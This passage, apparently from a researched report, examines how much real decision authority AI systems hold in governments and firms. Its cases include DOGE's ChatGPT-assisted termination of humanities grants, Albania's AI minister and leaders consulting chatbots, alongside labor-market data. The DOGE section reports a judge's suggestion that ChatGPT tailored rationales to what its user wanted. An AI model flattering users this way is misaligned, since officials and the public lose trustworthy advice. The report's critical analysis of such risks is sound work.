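The Department for Business and Trade made the most useful correction by counting time as lost if nobody used Copilot's output or if the employee did the task only because she had Copilot. This reduced the average saving from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. The department also watched 11 people do set tasks. Copilot users summarized reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, but they were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. Differences in skill could explain these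 results because so few people took part.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had increased productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. It had collected little data on productivity, so a gain could have gone undetected. Staff might also have spent the saved time on things that wouldn't appear in a count of finished work. Some said they used it for strategic tasks, and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

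None of the three trials examined decisions about members of the public. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licenses to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, who deal with benefit claimants. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable for their work than human resources and communications staff did, and one explained that every word matters in a legal text.

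An Australian government trial of the same product had similar results, also based on staff perceptions. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, 69% of respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster, and 61% agreed that it improved the quality of their work.

### AI-written text in official documents

Some of this drafting ends up in what governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) tested more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021, but in documents from the first four months of 2026 it flagged an average of 7% of the text from Chinese sources and 5% from American ones.

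In China, the share was highest at the internet regulator (13%), which writes many of the rules for AI services, and it was 11% at the science ministry. The highest American share was in an army journal (10%). The detector found no sign of AI writing in the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish their regulations.

That result is some evidence that US agencies don't routinely publish regulations written by AI. But the sample included only *Federal Register* documents that mentioned AI, 86 of them from 2026, and officials may have rewritten AI drafts enough that the detector missed them. The Chinese figures are less certain because few independent tests have checked how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study. Even a perfect detector couldn't show who chose a policy, since an official can dictate every point of a rule and have a chatbot write the sentences.

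### How ChatGPT helped to end 1,400 grants

The inventories don't cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) deployed, so they omit the best-documented case of a language model influencing public decisions in the United States. President Trump's administration created DOGE in early 2025 to cut waste and spending. That April, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars and writers, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. It was the agency's largest ever mass termination of grants, according to the judgment in two lawsuits over the terminations, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

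DOGE employees used ChatGPT to assess whether grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and it supplied a rationale with its answers. Kornfield writes in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that the case revealed DOGE's inner workings, partly because two DOGE members had to testify. Michael McDonald, the grant-making agency's acting chair, relied on information from subordinates when he canceled the grants, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The termination notices carried his signature.

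Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026, that the humanities grant terminations were unlawful. She found that DOGE had no authority to end the grants and that selecting them by viewpoint violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

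The judge found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, according to the Miami Herald. She also refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors, so officials couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes her suggestion that ChatGPT may have produced some rationales to fit what the user seemed to want.

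This finding is stronger evidence about real authority than any survey of managers, because it comes from sworn testimony about particular decisions. But people decided to target DEI, wrote the question and chose which grants to submit, and they could also have canceled grants that ChatGPT hadn't flagged. The finding therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made 1,400 decisions. ChatGPT decided which projects counted as DEI, to the extent that DOGE followed its answers. Comparing each answer with what happened to the grant would show how often DOGE followed them.

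The terminations were only partly reversible, even for people who won in court. The court reversed the decisions 13 months after the agency made them. According to Kornfield, the judge ordered the agency to rescind the termination letters but didn't order immediate payment. A researcher who had dismissed her assistants and taken another job might be unable to resume the project.

The Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against DEI, according to FedScoop. The tools' influence on grant decisions would depend on whether staff read each flagged grant or treat the flags as a list of grants to cancel.

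### Claude and the US military

Much less is public about military decisions. According to Brookings, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Outsiders don't know what Claude was asked or who checked its answers, so they can't tell whether it summarized reports or influenced the plan.

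After Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its software. Government Executive reports that agencies had listed 25 uses of Claude in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and the health department, compared with 102 uses of Copilot.

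The order was a small test of whether agencies can take work back from an AI system. If they switched to another company's model, they didn't depend on Claude but could still depend on language models. The dispute also shows that a supplier can hold some authority over a government's AI, at least until the government replaces that supplier.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system an official position, which ChatGPT did not have when DOGE used it. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, called Diella, as a minister in September 2025, and its title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Albanian Government. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* reports that Rama promised Diella would make public procurement "100 percent free of corruption". Keeping that promise would require substantial influence over who wins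 government contracts.

Diella's documented work has been much more limited. It started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people navigate the site and obtain documents. By September 2025, it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. An assistant that seals a certificate on request may be acting without routine review, the highest step in the loan example, but it decides very little if the person is already entitled to the certificate.

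Diella's title of minister also had a weak legal basis. In *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, the law firm Akin considers the appointment symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. Diella's makers answered in a speech to parliament that September, delivered through an avatar, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", according to Semini (2025) in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Analysts cited in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* said that a presidential mandate gave Rama authority over Diella's creation and functioning. The president did not call the role a ministerial post.

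Authority over procurement would show up in tender records, for example as bids that Diella ranked and awards that officials couldn't change. The government's figures instead count conversations and documents, which supports the view that Diella has been a service assistant with a minister's title.

Diella's website profile still carried the title of minister in 2026. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for using her face and voice without permission. The government also planned to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants by the end of 2026, to transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates. The assistants would have no vote, but a member who relied on the briefings and read out the responses could give her assistant real authority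 over what she said.

The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* cites a description of the project as "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. An avatar can't resign in disgrace or go to prison. If a tender went wrong, Rama and the officials who run the system would still be responsible, just as the US government was responsible for ChatGPT's output.

### What slows governments down and what speeds them up

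Albania's rule on who can be a minister and the American ruling on DOGE both limit who may hold formal authority, but neither prevents an official who holds it from following an AI's advice. The duties to give reasons and allow appeals could do more to keep officials in actual control of decisions, because officials have to be able to defend what they decided. Brookings notes that an agency can trace how an ordinary database query produced a surprising result, but may struggle to explain or reproduce the reasoning behind an AI's suggestion to deny a benefit.

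However, language models could weaken the duty to give reasons. Writing a reasoned refusal used to take an official some thought, but a chatbot can write a plausible reason for almost any decision in seconds, as DOGE's use of ChatGPT illustrates. The duty then protects people mainly if a supervisor, an appeal body or a court tests the reason.

More ordinary obstacles also slow American agencies:

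- Security rules require an agency to authorize a system after an assessment at a single point in time, and major changes usually trigger another one. This suits AI products that change every few months poorly.
- Budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.
- Collecting feedback from the public can require OMB's approval, which takes six to nine months.
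- Few staff have the right skills. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, just under 3% explicitly mentioned AI.

Because buying AI is hard, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to new ones. In Britain, worries about sensitive data limited how much some staff gained from Copilot.

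Heavy workloads, however, encourage agencies to use AI. One Justice Department entry in the inventory explains that "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints", and an agriculture entry mentions staff overburdened by handling documents manually. Staff cuts can increase the need for AI, but they can also remove the people who know how to run and check it. Many of the AI specialists hired under President Biden were still on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss.

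Technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them political cover to experiment. OMB's deputy director for management has suggested using AI to check whether agencies' work follows the president's intentions. That could strengthen an elected leader's control over the administration, but it could also make the government less dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an important check.

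Rules intended to slow risky uses can lead agencies to relabel them. Agencies had until April 2026 to make certain high-impact uses meet minimum safeguards or end those uses. FedScoop reports that around the deadline, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from uses. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but an agency that removes the label no longer has to apply the safeguards to that use.

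Courts can still examine the use of a language model that is no longer labeled as such, provided someone sues. Organizations such as the Authors Guild and the American Historical Association sued over the termination of humanities grants, and their lawyers could question DOGE employees under oath. A person who loses a small benefit may never learn that a language model influenced the decision, and is much less likely to be able to afford a lawsuit to find out.

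## Executives and political leaders who consult language models

A government's AI inventory doesn't record a minister asking a chatbot a question on her own phone. Yet one such question could matter more than thousands from her staff, because her decisions affect so many more people. A rough measure of a chatbot's effect is

number of consultations × share in which the advice changes the decision × people each decision affects

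Suppose 10,000 civil servants each ask a chatbot about one decision that affects five people, and the advice changes 2% of those decisions. It then affects 1,000 people:

10,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 1,000

Now suppose a minister asks once about a policy that affects five million people, with a 1% chance that the answer changes the policy. The expected number is 50,000:

1 × 0.01 × 5,000,000 = 50,000

The numbers are invented, and a minister may be harder to sway because officials, lawyers and a legislature also have a say. But her one question would matter less than the other 10,000 only if the answer had less than a 0.02% chance of changing the policy.

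Leaders who ask similar models may also get similar advice, so they could make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 mayors are choosing flood defenses, and each relies on a different adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. About ten mayors would choose badly, and the chance of 20 or more doing so is about 0.2%. If all 100 instead followed one model with the same error rate, the expected number of bad choices would still be ten, but there would be a 10% chance that all of them chose badly. The risk for real mayors would fall somewhere in between, since they would describe different rivers to the model and also hear from other people.

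### How much senior leaders use AI

Senior leaders use AI regularly but not for long. In the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey of executives, 35% used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours, according to Allen. The other 36% either didn't use it or used it for more than five hours. The survey doesn't distinguish routine uses, such as editing emails, from consulting AI on major decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor.

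Chatterji and colleagues found that executives were also fairly light users in OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas marketing and communications staff sent more messages than the average active user at their firm. Executives used the chatbot for many of the same things as everyone else, including documentation and communication. The researchers can't calculate what share of executives use the product, because they don't know how many executives each firm has. Also, if an assistant asked a question on her boss's behalf, the assistant would count as the user.

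In a 2025 survey sponsored by SAP, which sells business software with AI features, 44% of American executives said they would let AI's advice override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The first answer covers some cases that are not alarming, such as an executive who cancels a factory because AI found an error in the cost estimate. She may understand the new decision better than the old one. Both answers are executives' predictions of their own behavior, and SAP benefits if its customers believe that their competitors trust AI.

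### Leaders known to have asked a chatbot

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he used AI tools in his work to get a second opinion (Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese*, 2025). He didn't publish his questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers ever changed a policy. A leader who asks for a second opinion has presumably already formed his own and can compare the two.

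In March 2025, *New Scientist* published records of how Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT. It had obtained them under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what some scientific terms meant. Only the first question had much to do with policy. The records don't show whether he used the answer or what his officials had already told him on the subject.

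Major General William Taylor, a senior US Army commander in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he was using a chatbot to help with decisions affecting his soldiers' readiness. Taylor's statement is stronger than Kristersson's because it concerns decisions he makes as a commander. But it is not publicly known which decisions he meant or how often he followed the chatbot's advice.

An aide can also bring a chatbot into a leader's work. In November 2026, the *Mail on Sunday* published photographs connected with a speech that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave in Cardiff. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on the draft and that nobody had used the suggestions. It didn't say who had written the draft. Without the photographs, the public would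 probably never have heard that the aide had consulted ChatGPT.

#### Trump's questions to Grok

In December 2025, during a visit from Elon Musk, President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his own presidency and legacy, according to a *TIME* article quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told *TIME* that Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the mission to capture Maduro the following month.

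*TIME*'s account of Trump questioning Grok about the reaction to Maduro's capture depends on unnamed officials. The magazine included no response from the White House, Musk or his company xAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026).

Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) raises that possibility, but nothing in the reported exchange shows that he did. Trump asked about the reaction to a capture, not whether to attempt one, and he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. Grok's answer might have reassured him, or he might have ordered the mission whatever it said. Determining which is true would require knowing how likely he was to order the mission before he asked.

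The consultation may have had more effect on later decisions. People celebrated in the streets after the capture, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious", according to officials cited by *TIME*. But the forecast was easy to fulfill, because if only one Venezuelan in fifty had celebrated, more than half a million people would have been in the streets, whatever the rest of the country felt. A leader who gives a chatbot too much credit for such an answer may check the next one less carefully.

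Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve Trump's AI conversations because they may be official records, according to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that the lawmakers also objected to a president relying on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy, since its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated. Human advisers can also be wrong or self-interested, but a president usually knows who they are and can ask one to criticize another. He can't easily find out whether a company has adjusted how its model answers questions about Venezuela.

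These cases are evidence that leaders use chatbots, but none is good evidence that a chatbot changed a decision. They are also a poor guide to how common the practice is, because they became public through interviews, a records request, a photographer and an anonymous official. Leaders who consult chatbots and keep quiet about it would not appear among them.

### Experiments with managers

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. The participants saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups (Dataconomy, 2025). One group discussed the share with peers, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was not allowed to talk to peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

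Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

The changes in optimism and confidence are stronger evidence than the change in accuracy, because every forecast concerned the same company. Suppose the share price is $100, the peer group forecasts $101, and the ChatGPT group forecasts $108. The peer group will be more accurate if the price falls to $95, and the ChatGPT group will be more accurate if it rises to $112, even though the advice and reasoning are the same in both cases. Recruiting another 300 executives to forecast the same price would not remove this problem, because the researchers would need forecasts for many companies and months.

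Later research suggests why ChatGPT might have made the executives too optimistic. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast share returns over short periods. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models predicted that recent trends would continue, as people often do. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. This bias was hard to eliminate. ChatGPT would therefore have reinforced the optimism of any executive who was already excited by a rising share price.

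The experiment doesn't show that leaders should avoid chatbots. It had no group that used ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues, which is probably closer to how a board works. Forecasting a share price a month ahead is also an unusual task for a manager, and even professionals do it badly. Models have become much more capable since, but they could still be overconfident about something as unpredictable as a share price.

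In a simulated car industry where AI made the decisions itself, it beat human participants on profit and market share but did worse with unpredictable events, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). Simulations reward quick adjustment to data, but a chief executive may be most needed when something happens that the data don't cover. In the trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, which used real businesses, AI advice helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones. A leader's own judgment may therefore determine whether consulting a model improves her decisions.

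None of these experiments involved heads of government, who would be hard to recruit. A cabinet office could still study the effect of AI advice by having ministers write down their preferred option before they see the advice, then recording how often they change their choice and why.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

Leaders of AI companies use language models heavily in their own organizations and influence how other leaders think about these models. In November 2026, they argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI much more intelligent than humans.

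Madison Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) set off an argument over handing authority to AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

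Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at Anthropic's rivals publicly supported human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

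According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea". For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, he wrote that more autonomy was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he added that society might need to slow some uses to limit job losses or to stop AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

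Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. Amodei cited essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight, but he did not address his earlier remarks about turning decisions over, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

The stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" that month. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The criticism may be fair, but it could apply to Anthropic too, since Claude Code no longer asks many users to approve each action.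 All these companies have commercial and political reasons to sound reassuring while much of the public is worried about AI.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing works well at the extremes, since designing a drug is clearly a task and writing a country's laws is clearly governing. It is less helpful for most of the decisions organizations are now considering handing over. Refusing a disability pension, for example, is a task for the agency that processes the claim, but it is also an exercise of government power over the applicant. The distinction also doesn't cover advice. A president who asks a chatbot about an invasion and follows the answer hasn't formally handed over governance, and neither Altman's stated position nor Amodei's would rule this out.

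## What employment, spending and output data imply

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence as institutions depend less on their labor. Economic statistics don't record a president's question to a chatbot, but they would look very different if the economy no longer needed human work. If AI were replacing labor on a large scale, jobs, wages and workers' share of income should eventually fall, and firms should spend more on AI and less on people.

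These data can't show who makes the decisions inside a firm that keeps its staff. A bank whose 20 loan officers approve nearly everything an AI recommends has the same payroll as one whose 20 officers study every file. A firm can also cut jobs without handing over much authority, for example by replacing half its call center staff with a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours.

### What firms report about their own staff

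In the Census Bureau's survey of winter 2025–26, AI-related job cuts occurred at only 2% of firms, as Bonney and colleagues report. They give this figure alongside percentages for firms that use AI. If it refers only to those firms, the share of all firms is about 0.4%:

0.18 × 0.02 ≈ 0.004

Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI for tasks made no significant difference. Firms that were already cutting costs may have bought more AI and reduced staff, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts. But it suggests that the 2% figure could rise as AI spreads to more functions.

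*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Their answers, weighted to represent the whole economy, imply that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Companies with at least 500 employees expected to cut 0.7% of jobs, while smaller ones expected slight growth. Executives also expected routine clerical work's share of jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years.

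These executives rated better decision-making and management as a more important reason to invest in AI than lower labor costs (2.7 against 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4). AI could therefore gain influence over decisions well before payrolls shrink.

On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and headcount implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue may come later. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, as the experienced software developers in METR's first trial did.

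*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee at large listed companies. It measured adoption by having a language model grade the companies' annual filings from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% of the companies had integrated AI deeply into their business, and another 10% used it in production. Two-thirds of these adopters were technology companies. With so few adopters in other industries, a gain of around 1% would be hard to detect.

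### Replacing freelancers and hiring employees

The median firm in the executive survey had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, probably less than the cost of one full-time office worker. AI can cost much less than the work it replaces, so a budget this small does not rule out replacing many people.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) estimated this difference from payments made through Ramp, the expense-software company where he works. He studied firms that had hired freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. More than half of those paying the marketplaces in spring 2022 paid them nothing three years later. The marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The rise was more than five times the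 fall, so most of the AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing these freelancers.

Stevens then compared firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees. Each $1 drop in freelance spending came with $0.03 of extra AI spending in the most reliant group and $0.30 in the next. At the first rate, $35,000 of AI spending would replace about $1.2 million of freelance work, and at the second, about $117,000.

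However, the most reliant firms spent more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT came out, as Stevens acknowledges. He also grouped firms by their spending in a single quarter, and a firm that had hired freelancers for a one-off project would have cut back later even without AI.

Employees have fared better than freelancers at firms that buy a lot of AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links payments made through Ramp to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. The firms that spent most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over their first two years of use than similar firms that hadn't yet started. Entry-level jobs grew by 12%, and customer service jobs grew too. Firms that spent less on AI showed no significant change.

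A company that expects to expand may buy AI and hire people at the same time, and the firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than those that never did. Growing adopters could also take customers from competitors that then cut jobs, so total employment might fall even if every adopter grew. In Critch's story, automated firms gain this kind of competitive advantage. But spending on AI doesn't measure how many decisions a firm has delegated, so the result only weakly supports his story.

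### Where jobs have declined

The dispute over job losses is mostly about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. According to Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), the August 2026 version of the payroll study reports a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in the occupations where AI can do the most tasks. A separate study by Tucker found a 12.4% decline among workers aged 22–24.

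Part of the gap in the payroll study appeared before generative AI, and it shrinks when the researchers account for education. Meng and Chen found similar declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Remote work is another possible cause. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research showing that jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home, and that the link between AI and fewer junior hires weakens when remote work is also considered. Higher interest rates seem to explain only part of the decline. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that exposed occupations were more sensitive to interest rates.

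Danish data allow a more direct test because Humlum and Vestergaard know which employers encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots were displacing young workers, the decline should be larger at those workplaces. According to Meng and Chen, it wasn't concentrated there. This fits the conclusion of Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. But employers could also hold back hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, whether or not they encourage chatbot use now.

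Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace.

| Decline | Comparison | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans in exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Remote work, interest rates, differences in education |
| Young Danes | Workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots | Anything that affected both kinds of workplace |
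| American white-collar jobs | Continuation of the 2005–19 trend | Interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom |
| Spending on freelancers at the firms that relied on them most | Firms that relied on freelancers less | A decline that began before ChatGPT, one-off projects coming to an end |

The size of the white-collar job shortfall depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If growth would have slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 even without AI, the expected number of jobs would now be about 0.7 million lower, which would remove almost half of the shortfall.

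In an experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more staff, and randomly varied whether the work was standardized or required judgment. When it required judgment, managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. They expected AI to reduce hiring of both junior and experienced workers, but juniors more. If firms act this way, junior jobs could disappear while people still make most important decisions, at least until firms run short of employees who have learned to make them.

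### What a finding of no effect rules out

Most studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI have found no clear fall in employment, but AI may still have displaced some workers. Suppose a study estimates that employment in exposed jobs fell by 1% relative to other jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 2% rise. The interval includes zero, so the study can't establish that AI eliminated any jobs. It is evidence against a 10% fall but not against a 3% fall.

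Meng and Chen therefore ask how large a fall AI could have caused by now. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18–64 spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and workers reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. That is about 36 hours saved for every 100 hours of use. If employers had used all the saved time to cut jobs, the response would be 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale.

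They then re-estimated an employment comparison by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, and found that the data allowed a response of up to 0.39. That is above 0.36, the response expected if employers turned every saved hour into lost jobs, so the data can't rule out either that outcome or no job cuts at all. A second comparison had a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35, so it also couldn't rule out that every saved hour became lost jobs.

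The same figures also give a rough upper limit on total job losses. Multiplying the highest response by the highest share of hours spent with AI gives about 2.5% of employment:

0.39 × 0.063 ≈ 0.025

This is approximate because Meng and Chen's scale is logarithmic. It also relies on their assumptions that all occupations respond to AI in the same way and that time spent with AI is proportional to exposure. The true limit could be higher, since surveys of workers' time may miss agents that run unattended. Still, a loss of a few percent would fall far short of the replacement of most human labor that Kulveit's story requires.

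### Workers' share of income

The U.S. labor share, the percentage of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

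A broader measure has also reached a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the pattern holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier one, which covers only businesses outside farming.

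The labor share of US national income began to fall well before language models. It stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to decline in 2001, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

The latest drop doesn't look like mass replacement of workers either. The labor share is labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the second quarter, businesses' labor costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while their prices rose at 7.4%. Over one quarter, that difference would reduce a share of 53.7%, the first-quarter figure, to about 52.9%:

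53.7 × (1.012 ÷ 1.074)^¼ ≈ 52.9

After inflation, hourly pay therefore fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, while hours worked rose slightly. Labor's share would have fallen even if output per hour hadn't grown. AI could still have contributed to that fall without replacing anyone, for example by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power.

Labor's share of output probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. Labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so the share fell unless prices dropped at least as fast.

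If AI took over enough work for businesses to produce the same output with half the human hours, productivity, or output per hour worked, would double. That quarter's 3.6% growth is an annualized rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947, and at that pace productivity takes about 33 years to double.

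Productivity has grown faster since late 2019 than in the 12 years before, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

A lasting fall in the labor share would matter to Kulveit's argument whatever its cause, because most households influence what firms produce by spending their wages. Tax-funded benefits could replace some of that income, but people would then depend more on governments to keep providing it.
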